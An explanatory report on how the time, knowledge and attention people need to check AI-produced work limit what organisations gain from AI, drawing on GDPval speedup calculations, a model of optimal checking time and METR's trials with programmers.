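# Human checking and judgement as limits on the value of AI in organisations

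## What checking AI output means, and why its value may depend on it

AI models now write reports, computer code, spreadsheets and legal drafts faster than their recipients can check whether they are right. Some economists, engineers and management researchers argue that this gap limits what an organisation can gain from AI, because the gain depends more on how much of the output people can check than on how much the models produce. Others expect the limit to fade as models improve. Both sides use words such as "verification" and "judgement" loosely, and a routine piece of office work is enough to show how the meanings differ.

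Suppose a manufacturer is considering a large advance payment to a supplier. An analyst in the finance department receives a six-page brief that an AI model has written from the supplier's annual filings. The brief reads well. Its main finding is that the supplier's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) rose from 8% to 11% in a year, on revenue of $400 million. It recommends making the payment.

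Before anyone can act on the brief, the analyst has to find each number in the filings and check that it belongs to the right company, year and currency. The 11% margin matches the filings, which report an operating profit of $44 million. But a note many pages later shows that $14 million of that profit came from the sale of a warehouse, and there was no such sale the year before. Without it, the profit is $30 million and the margin is 7.5%, so the supplier's ordinary business got slightly worse. Every figure in the brief was accurate, but its main finding was wrong. Someone must now decide whether a supplier with a 7.5% margin is safe enough to receive the money, and perhaps whether the margin was the right thing to check, since the real worry is that the supplier will run out of cash.

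### The terms

*Checking*, which much of the literature calls verification, means finding out whether a finished output is correct and fit for its purpose. An analyst who traces the 11% to the filing learns only whether the number is correct, and must also find the warehouse to learn whether the number is fit for a decision about an advance. Checking also has no obvious end. In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), an opinion article on the Kansas Press Association's site, Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out that a writer generally knows when a piece of work is done, while a checker cannot tell in advance whether there is a mistake to find, where it is or what kind it is. The brief, for example, did not tell the analyst that there was a warehouse to look for.

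*Review* is checking by someone other than the person or system that produced the work. An analyst can review a brief that a model wrote, but the model itself can only check it.

*Judgement* means deciding what is wanted, which trade-offs to make and whether a result is good enough to act on. People use it before the brief is written, to choose the question, and again afterwards, to decide whether to pay. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, distinguishes judgement from checking by separating the effort of specifying a task from the effort of checking the result. The effort of specifying remains even where a machine could check every output perfectly, because knowing whether an output is correct does not tell anyone what the correct output would be. For example, a perfect fact-checker would have caught the warehouse error but would not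 have shown the manufacturer that it needed to ask about cash.

The analyst knew to check the notes because of *domain knowledge*, the understanding of a field that lets a person see that a plausible output is wrong. A colleague who did not know that a one-off gain can be included in operating profit would have confirmed the 11% and stopped there. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey writes in a Social Europe article, *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), that people who check AI output still need the knowledge that the AI was supposed to replace. Many people who now commission such output lack that knowledge. Victoria University of Wellington's *Like drinking from a firehose* (2026) describes a new kind of employee who knows how to prompt AI tools and quickly produces proposals, reports and presentations in fields outside their own expertise.

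*Realised productivity* is the gain that reaches finished work that somebody uses. Suppose the analyst would have needed eight hours to write the brief and instead spends three hours checking the model's version. This would save five hours by Frey's measure of net productivity, which is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent making sure it can be trusted. But the manufacturer gains only if somebody uses the brief, which won't happen if it sits on the head of finance's desk for a month while the supplier finds the money elsewhere. Feigh argues that the speed of the first draft is an incomplete measure, and that what matters is whether people and AI together produce trustworthy work at a lower total cost. Software companies can most easily see the difference between faster drafting and realised productivity, because they can count both the changes programmers propose and the releases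 that reach users.

### What models can produce at the end of 2026

Drafting has become cheap and quick, even for long and complicated work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations and operates ordinary office software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. *Agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human involvement, now work for days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November, lists engineering work on loosely defined problems, directing hundreds of subordinate agents at once, and producing financial reports that could take a week of effort. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model formalised the proof of Fermat's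 Last Theorem in 30 hours. The model costs $40 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, so the text of a six-page brief costs well under a dollar, though the filings it reads and the reasoning it does add to the bill.

Independent testers report similar results. METR, a research group that rates agents by how long their tasks would take a human expert, found that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In May 2026 it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set does not extend far enough. The tasks are mostly software problems with clear success criteria, and METR stresses that they are cleaner than real work. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test built on messier office projects.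 Industry experts designed these multi-week projects, in which each task draws on hundreds of emails, chat threads, company documents and data exports, some of them contradictory. Leading models needed around 20 minutes a task, but in June the best of them met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Models have improved quickly since then, and Claude Opus 5, a model from July, has already dropped to fifteenth place on the current leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

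The manufacturer can have its brief in less than an hour, and fifty of them by the evening, but it is harder to say whether the finance department can believe any one of them. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that closely resembles the supplier case. It has 80 quantitative questions about real spreadsheets and documents, and an agent must answer each one five times. The best model in August got 54% of the questions right on all five attempts. By early December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 62.5%, or 50 questions out of 80, on the live *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. The highest score for a single attempt was 71.3%, so more than one answer in four was still wrong. Artificial Analysis chose the questions, so these results are not an error rate for everyday office work. The way the models failed is more informative. The firm sorted 1,567 failed attempts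 by ten leading models and found that in 57% of them the model had settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and then defended it. Treating a profit that includes a warehouse sale as an ordinary year's profit would be a mistake of this kind, and the finished text might show no sign of it.

A user who gets one answer from an agent that is right most of the time therefore does not know whether that answer is correct. Inkling 2 Mini, another model on the leaderboard, found the correct answer at least once in five attempts on 91.3% of the questions, but averaged 71.0% on a single attempt.

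### The argument in four premises

The case for checking as a limit on the value of AI has four premises.

1. An output is worth something to an organisation only when the organisation can rely on it.
2. Relying on it requires checking and judgement by people.
3. The time, knowledge and attention of those people do not grow with the output.
4. Nothing else can do this work in their place.

If all of this is true, the amount of work people can check and judge limits the value an organisation gets from AI, however much its models produce. If an analyst can properly check two briefs a day, a model that raises the supply from one brief a day to two is useful, but raising it further to fifty adds nothing the organisation can use.

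The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They model a falling cost of automating work and a cost of checking it that stays tied to human time, and conclude that "realized economic value remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". The model is theoretical, so the cap follows from their assumptions about the two costs, not from measurement. "Strictly" is too strong if an organisation can get some value from unchecked work, because checking would then hold back the total without capping it. Feigh shares the worry, but in her reading the studies so far do not establish that checking levies a universal "tax" on AI's gains.

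The premise about reliance is easiest to accept where someone has to answer for the result. Frey argues that in law, medicine, regulated finance, engineering and public policy, AI output is a draft, not a finished product. He gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, which filed an emergency motion containing invented citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The firm's own review missed them, and opposing counsel found them. The objection to the premise is that plenty of output is useful unchecked, because its mistakes do little harm and are soon noticed.

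People have to check AI output partly because they remain responsible for it. Feigh traces this difficulty to the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 described automated systems that exercise practical authority while a human remains responsible for what they do. Checking is also needed because readers can no longer judge the effort behind a document by its appearance. Fahn and Li, of the University of Hong Kong, observe that length, polish and coherence used to be fair signs that somebody had put effort into a memo. A model produces all three with almost no effort, and the reader learns nothing about whether a document is true until someone spends time checking it. Sceptics can reply that people trust a pocket calculator on its record, without checking each sum.

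People's capacity to check output is limited by the hours in a day, whatever the models do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* puts standard reports, like the supplier brief, among the tasks that an agent can produce but a person must review, where human effort rises in proportion to volume. Some firms are also cutting the number of people available. In Victoria University of Wellington's article, a senior manager at a large multinational told the researchers that the goal was to use AI to shrink the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Better tools and training could, however, let each person check far more in an hour, as Catalini and colleagues themselves hope.

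Machines could do the checking as well. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut, because a model that checks another model may well share its blind spots. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports Catalini's view that this creates a false sense of confidence. The counterargument is that models already test much of their own work and get better at checking as they get better at everything else.

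The economist Pascual Restrepo goes furthest among those who expect the limit to fade. In his 2025 model, which Catalini and colleagues discuss at length, machines eventually take over every task essential to growth. People are left with inessential work, growth follows the supply of computing power, and living standards can rise without human effort. The model describes an end state but doesn't date its arrival, so even if it is right, firms could still be short of reviewers next year.

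Those who think people will stay essential disagree about what people will be needed for. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a tool that replaces the effort of carrying out an improvement but makes human judgement about where to improve more valuable. Catalini, Hui and Wu discuss that work but doubt that judgement will stay in human hands, because agents that plan and act by themselves are increasingly taking it over. They think what remains scarce is the ability to establish that an agent did the right thing and to bear the loss if it did not.

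The three positions differ on what people would still have to do in the supplier case. If Restrepo is right, a machine will one day find the warehouse, weigh the advance and decide, and the manufacturer will lose nothing by leaving the analyst out. Agrawal and colleagues think somebody at the manufacturer would still have to think of asking about cash. Catalini and colleagues think the difficulty comes after the machine has decided, when the manufacturer has to find someone who can tell whether $14 million of the profit came from a warehouse.

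## The cost of checking one piece of work

The analyst with the supplier brief spent three hours checking what would have taken eight hours to write. As long as checking takes three hours, even a model that wrote the brief instantly and without mistakes would make the job only 2.7 times as fast as doing it by hand.

The same accounting applies to any AI-assisted task. Someone specifies the task, waits for the draft, checks it and repairs any errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the greatest possible speedup as H/(P + L + V), where H is the time in minutes the task takes by hand, P the time spent specifying it, L the time spent waiting and V the time spent checking. A more accurate model leaves less to repair, and a faster one shortens the wait, but neither changes P or V by itself. Lijo, an independent researcher, presents the formula as a case of Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule from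 computer design under which the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole.

A worker can always get past this ceiling by checking less, so how long a task takes is, on its own, a poor measure of time saved. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted page of company figures, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong numbers and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skims it and passes it on after six. The second analyst looks far more productive but has only put off 28 minutes of work, and whoever finds the two wrong numbers may lose much more time than that. Lijo therefore wants every claim about time saved to include a count of *escaped defects*, the errors that remain when the worker hands the work over.

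To compare the time saved with the extra errors, Lijo divides the minutes a tool saves per task by the extra escaped defects per task, and calls the result the *break-even defect cost*. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, its break-even defect cost is 600 minutes, so it saves time overall only if an escaped defect takes less than ten hours to put right. Lijo's figure is about 48 minutes for consultants who used GPT-4 on a task that researchers had picked because the model handled it badly. At that level, the tool would be worth using if the extra defects were typos in internal notes, but probably not if they were wrong answers given to clients.

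### OpenAI's figures for office work

The best-known numbers for these accounts come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations to compare AI models with professionals. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by the models against the human expert's. The blinding was imperfect because the name of Grok, xAI's model, sometimes appeared in its work.

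The experts took 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks by hand, according to their own reports, which other professionals validated. Graders needed 109 minutes the first time they assessed a given task, and Patwardhan and colleagues used that as an estimate of how long a professional would take to review an AI draft. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. (That share probably includes ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 under the label "wins or ties".)

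Dividing 404 minutes by 4.5 gives a speedup of 90, and OpenAI announced the benchmark with the statement that frontier models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues added the human work back in. Suppose an expert asks for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough, which happens 61% of the time. The expected time is

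4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

and 404/360 is a speedup of 1.12. Suppose instead that the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. At a 39% acceptance rate this takes 1/0.39, or about 2.6, rounds of 113.5 minutes each. The total is 291 minutes and the speedup is 1.39. Even if every first draft were acceptable, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes on each task, so the speedup could not exceed 3.56. If GPT-5 had written its drafts twice as fast, that ceiling would have risen only to 3.63, whereas halving the review time would have raised it to 6.8. The costs are just as lopsided. A GPT-5 draft cost about 76 cents and the review $86.

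Newer models have scored higher than GPT-5. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and its *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The table applies the same formulas to these acceptance rates. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 rows are OpenAI's own results, while the lower three rows reuse GPT-5's drafting time and the 109-minute review time.

| Share of drafts accepted | Model with that score | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
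|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 39% | GPT-5 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 70.9% | GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 2.52 |
| 84.9% | GPT-5.5 | 2.32 | 3.02 |
| 100% | none | 3.56 | 3.56 |

By these formulas, GPT-5.5's better drafts would double an expert's speed, while GPT-5 barely improved it. Most of the possible gain from better drafts has already been made, because even a perfect model could raise GPT-5.5's one-try figure by only about half. A model must produce an acceptable draft about 28% of the time before it saves any time. GPT-4o fell short of that, so an expert who used it and reviewed every draft would have finished later than one who ignored it.

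OpenAI has since changed what it publishes. The professional-work table in its *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives only a rating from Artificial Analysis's adapted version of GDPval. That rating ranks models against each other and can't be converted into the share of drafts an expert would accept. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra have no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points below the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the adapted benchmark, so models do not get better at this kind of work with every release.

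Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the work and on who judges it. The Remote Labor Index, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judged the work of Claude Fable 5, an earlier relative of Fable 5.2, to be at least as good as the paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. As an illustration only, since GDPval's times come from different tasks, combining them with a 15.8% acceptance rate would make the one-try workflow about 12% slower than working by hand. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on the group's rubric. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2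 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

OpenAI's formulas are too pessimistic in some ways. They assume that an expert who rejects a draft redoes the whole task, although many rejected drafts need only small repairs. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked another set of graders how bad GPT-5's losing drafts were, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If experts rejected only the bad and catastrophic drafts, GPT-5 would have had an acceptance rate of around 82% and a speedup of about 2.2. The bar for acceptance therefore affects the result as much as a generation or two of models. Patwardhan and colleagues add that, with practice, professionals would learn to write better requests and review faster.

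Other omissions make the formulas overstate the speedup. They include no time for writing the request, because each task came with a complete one. When the OpenAI team cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The formulas also assume the reviewer's verdict is correct, though pairs of human graders agreed only 71% of the time, and they leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Because repair time is uncertain, Lijo gives a range for GPT-5's one-try speedup, from 1.12 if rejected drafts must be fully redone to 3.56 if they take no time to fix.

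### How long it pays to check

The 3.56 ceiling assumes that an expert reviews every draft for 109 minutes, however good the drafts become. In practice, people sensibly spend less time looking for mistakes when mistakes are rare, and Lijo has a mathematical model of how much less.

The model treats checking as a search for something that may not be there, using mathematics from a 1946 US Navy report on search. Call the share of drafts with a defect that matters the *error rate*, q. If a draft has a defect, the worker needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after V minutes of checking is

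1 − e^(−V/κ).

In Lijo's worked example, κ is 5 minutes and each extra minute of checking catches fewer defects than the one before. Five minutes would catch 63% of defects, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%.

A defect that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair, here 10. One that the worker misses costs somebody c minutes later on, here 600, so finding it saves c − R, or 590 minutes. The first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of about q/κ and therefore saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. When one draft in ten is wrong, that first minute saves almost twelve. Checking is worth starting only if the first minute saves more than a minute, which means only if the error rate is above

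q† = κ/(c − R) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%.

Above that threshold the worker should carry on until the next minute would save only one minute. The benefit of a further minute shrinks by the factor e^(−V/κ) as the search goes on, so the stopping point comes when q·e^(−V/κ) has fallen to q†. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†).

| Error rate of drafts | Best checking time | Share of defects caught | Drafts handed over with a defect |
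|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that the customer receives just as many faulty briefs when the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes, although the worker saves eleven and a half minutes a draft. The worker uses the whole improvement to check less, and is right to, because an extra minute of checking would not save enough to justify the time. In this model, quality improves only when the error rate drops below the threshold and the worker stops checking altogether.

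Checking time also falls with the logarithm of the error rate. If a missed defect does enough harm to put the threshold below 0.1%, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% saves as much checking as raising it from 90% to 99%, although the gain looks much smaller on a leaderboard.

While an organisation is still checking, it can get cleaner work only by changing something other than the AI's accuracy. One way is to make defects easier to find. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold would halve to 0.42%, and half as many defects would escape. The best checking time for drafts with a 10% error rate would also fall, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. Raising the cost of a missed defect also leads to cleaner work, but through longer checks.

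All of this assumes that the worker knows the error rate. Suppose drafts are wrong 10% of the time but the worker believes the figure is 1%. The worker then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and finds fewer errors to repair, which appears to save about 12 minutes a draft. But defects escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Each escaped defect takes up 600 minutes, so the extra ones add about 46 minutes a draft. The net loss is 33.5 minutes a draft, and most of it may fall on someone else. Lijo gives the loss from trusting an AI m times too much as κ(m − 1 − ln m), provided that the worker still does some checking. A worker who makes the opposite mistake, believing the drafts are ten times worse than they are, loses only 7 minutes on each.

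A manager who ranked people by briefs finished per hour would therefore reward the worker who trusts the AI too much. The formula also suggests that an organisation unsure of its AI's error rate should use a high estimate.

The exact numbers depend on five assumptions: a draft has at most one important defect, the search follows the exponential curve, repairs are sound, the worker sets a checking time in advance and keeps to it, and the worker takes into account all the downstream harm from a missed defect. Lijo tested dropping some of these assumptions. With other detection curves, the logarithmic rule fails and the escape rate no longer stays fixed. If the worker stops at the first defect instead of finishing the check, 0.60% of all drafts get through with a defect when the error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%, so a better AI makes the finished work slightly worse. The result about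 over-trust holds whatever the shape of the detection curve. Someone who underestimates the error rate will never choose to check more than someone who knows it, and will never let fewer defects through.

The assumption about downstream cost looks the least realistic for people at work. A worker who personally loses only a tenth of the 600 minutes would have a threshold of 10%, and would send on drafts that are wrong one time in ten without checking them. The model is therefore a better guide to how much checking an organisation should want than to how much it will get. Lijo has tested its predictions only on AI reviewers, so nobody yet knows how closely human checkers follow it.

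### Whether better models end checking

One objection is that this limit on AI's value is temporary, even if the equations above are correct. Error rates are falling quickly, and by Lijo's reasoning, people should stop checking once those rates drop below the threshold. That would remove the ceiling that checking puts on speedup. On GDPval's figures, accepting GPT-5's drafts unread would have raised an expert's maximum speedup from 3.56 to 90.

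Lijo replies that a low error rate saves checking only when somebody knows the rate is low, and finding that out takes checking. Suppose an organisation audits a series of AI drafts and finds no defects. An AI with error rate q produces k clean drafts in a row with probability (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.85%, the organisation needs a run of clean drafts so long that an AI with an error rate of exactly 0.85% would produce it only one time in twenty. That takes 352 drafts, or roughly three divided by the 0.85% threshold.

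The audits have to be thorough, because a hurried one could miss a defect and count the draft as clean. Under the assumptions above, a fifteen-minute audit still misses one defect in twenty, and 352 of them take 88 hours. A bank that produces thousands of similar briefs a month could easily pay for that. If the manufacturer's finance department orders forty supplier briefs a year, it would need almost nine years to collect the sample. Strictly, each new kind of brief and each new model needs its own count, and OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second half of 2026.

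A model that is good enough would often fail the test too. If its true error rate is 0.5%, well below the threshold, the chance of 352 clean drafts in a row is only about 17%. The organisation would usually find a defect before then, and would need about 560 drafts in total, with no second defect, to reach the same confidence.

The objection is stronger where mistakes do little harm. If a missed defect wastes one hour instead of ten, the threshold rises to 10% and 29 clean drafts are enough. Many summaries, internal notes and first sketches are like this, and people who use them unchecked may be behaving sensibly. Organisations can also learn about error rates without special audits, for instance from customers' complaints, although they hear only about the defects that someone notices. The reply is still strong for mistakes that do more harm. On Artificial Analysis's spreadsheet and document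 questions, which are probably harder than most office work, even the best model's error rate on a single attempt was more than thirty times the threshold in Lijo's example.

### METR's measurements of programmers

The formulas show how checking could use up the time that AI saves. Finding out how long assisted work takes in practice requires timing people on the same kind of work with and without AI. METR has made the most careful attempts at this, with programmers.

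Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. The developers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each that they meant to do anyway. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models now long out of date. Fixing the list of tasks before the draw prevented a common error in such studies, where AI seems to raise output because people split the same work into more pieces.

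With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed the cut had been 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of nearly 40%.

The evidence does not show that checking caused the whole slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings show them spending 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Some of their testing and debugging was presumably checking too, so 9% is a minimum. If reviewing and waiting had been their only remaining work, they could have worked up to about six times as fast, according to the ceiling formula. They fell far short of that because they still had to do most of the programming themselves. Becker and colleagues found evidence for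 five causes of the slowdown, including unreliable AI, the size of the projects, and the developers' familiarity with the code, which was much greater than the AI's. They warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

The 19% estimate is also imprecise. Becker and colleagues give an interval of 2% to 39%. Lijo reproduced the result from the public data, but his interval, calculated with a method suited to so few developers, just includes zero. He also found that although the typical task took 19% longer, the developers' total hours rose by 24%. Because each task was done only once, either with AI or without, the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

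The gap between the tools' perceived and measured effects on the developers' speed is better established. It matters for the theory of checking because workers can choose a sensible amount of checking only if they have a fair idea of how the AI performs. These developers had used the tools for many hours on work they knew extremely well, yet they misjudged the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Speed and error rates are different things to judge, but this result gives little reason to expect that people will estimate error rates well by feel.

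METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that write and test code largely by themselves. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, though the change from the first trial is in the direction one would expect from better models.

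METR calls these data unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and those who expect the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

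Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more *value* their work had because of AI, respondents gave lower answers, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. METR had expected a difference, because AI makes some work so quick that people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that hardly needs one. They finish it many times faster than they could by hand, but it adds little to the project. The value question is closer to realised productivity, and even its highest median is well below the reported gain in speed.

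There are good reasons to discount both figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well be keener on AI than the rest. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between AI's perceived and measured effects, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to examine the work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent also said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial was under way then, and its developers were just as sure that AI was helping them, but they were taking longer with it.

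## What makes an output cheap or costly to check

Some outputs take seconds to check, while others take days or longer. A programmer learns almost at once whether code compiles, but an investor who backs a company on an AI model's advice may need years to find out whether the advice was good. Lijo's model and OpenAI's figure of 109 minutes do not account for this difference, because the model starts from a fixed time to find a defect and the figure is an average over many kinds of office work.

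In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of checking a piece of work with the effort of doing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A model that writes essays therefore saves little time for anyone who checks every statement.

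A check can be easy and still take as much work as the original task. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads one number from a particular table in each of a million PDFs. To check an answer, a person has to open the PDF, find the table and read the number, which is everything the model had to do.

The table compares four outputs that a firm might get from a model.

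| Output | Ready-made test | Where the evidence is | What the checker must know | When the outcome becomes clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that may not compile | The compiler | In the code | Very little | Within seconds |
| A fee copied from a contract | None, but anyone can compare it with the clause | In one clause | How the contract defines its terms | When somebody disputes an invoice |
| A client's regulatory classification | Numerical thresholds for part of it | In the client's accounts and the rules | How the rules apply to this client | Perhaps never |
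| A decision to invest in a company | None | In many places, and some of it does not exist yet | The business, its market and the investor's aims | After years |

### Tests

A good test lets people check an output without redoing the work, but somebody has to prepare it. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and that a thorough set of test cases does the same for a coding exercise. If a test takes ten hours to build and saves half an hour per check, it takes twenty outputs to recover the time spent building it.

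Tests cover only what their writers thought to check. A program that charges customers twice can still compile. A script that recalculated the supplier's margin from the filings would get 11% and pass the brief, even though that figure includes the warehouse sale.

Wei also argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks with an agreed right answer and a quick, reliable test that works on many attempts at once. If so, models will improve fastest on work that people could already check easily, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be in work that needs an expert.

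### Sources

Most of the work of checking a contract fee is finding the right clause. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes the same problem among journalists who use a model to extract officers' names from police records on the use of force. The project covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and the journalists often check an answer by reading the whole document. An engineer's search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain" cut review time to a seventh, but it missed relevant passages and flagged many irrelevant ones.

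Asking a model to cite its sources helps a reviewer less than one might expect. Lin and colleagues asked three older models which sentences their answers came from, then asked the original question again with only those sentences as context. The models gave the same answer in only 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues' own method searches for a short passage that still produces the answer and in which every sentence is needed to produce it. Across five collections of documents, a reviewer using this method would have to read 3% to 12% of the text, compared with 26% to 65% using the models' own citations, assuming that a reviewer who gets a bad citation has to read the whole document. These figures are shares of text, not measured reading times, though eight people who tried the method rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness.

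A passage can produce an answer without showing that the answer is right. Lin and colleagues give the example of a scientific paper's publication year, which may also appear in its reference list beside a different paper. The supplier brief would be harder still, because the shortest passage that produces an 11% margin is the two lines giving revenue and operating profit, so the method would cut the note about the warehouse.

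Catalini and colleagues place some hope in another kind of trace, a cryptographic record of the model, data and people behind an output. Such a record could prove that the brief came from the supplier's real filings, but nobody doubted that in this case.

For sources to help, people also have to use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a system that matched each claim in an AI answer with evidence from research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted its answers less than answers with ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from making much use of the evidence.

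Even simple extracted information can take considerable time to check. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators each extracted information from two trial protocols, starting with an empty spreadsheet for one and correcting a spreadsheet that an AI had filled in for the other. The median time fell from 150 minutes to 90, so checking and correcting the AI's work still took 60% as long as doing the job by hand.

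### Context

A regulatory classification may rest on three figures that anyone could trace to the client's accounts in a few minutes. But the checker must also know which rule applies, how it defines each figure and whether the client falls under an exception, and the output may not include this information.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes the same difficulty with scientific papers. A reviewer has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions and decide whether the evidence supports the claims. The paper's author had these connections in mind, but the prose obscures many of them, so every new reviewer has to reconstruct them. Ma adds that if an AI wrote the paper, perhaps nobody ever worked them out.

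When a person has produced a piece of work, reviewers can ask them to explain it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about how they check complicated logic in a *pull request*, a proposed change to a body of code. When a person had written the code, 70.9% said they would ask for clarification, compared with 50.0% when an AI had written it. This is probably because the person who prompted the AI often can't explain the code as well as someone who wrote it could. The survey records what reviewers say they do, so it doesn't show how much longer they take without those explanations.

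### Catalini, Hui and Wu's two cost curves

Catalini and colleagues build their theory around the last column of the table, the time before the outcome becomes clear. They give every task in the economy two costs. The cost to automate it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to check the result is

expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

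*Feedback delay* is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. They divide this delay by experience because an expert can foresee part of the outcome. Automation gets cheaper with every new data centre, but checking depends on people who need years to become good at it.

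Experience does not necessarily make checking cheaper, because experienced people are paid more. Suppose a junior analyst earns $60 an hour and has one unit of experience, while a senior analyst earns $240 and has three. By the formula, an output with a 12-hour feedback delay takes the junior 12 hours to check, at a cost of $720, and the senior four hours, at a cost of $960. The two would cost the same if the senior earned $180 an hour, so experts cost more to use when their pay rises by a larger factor than their experience. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease".

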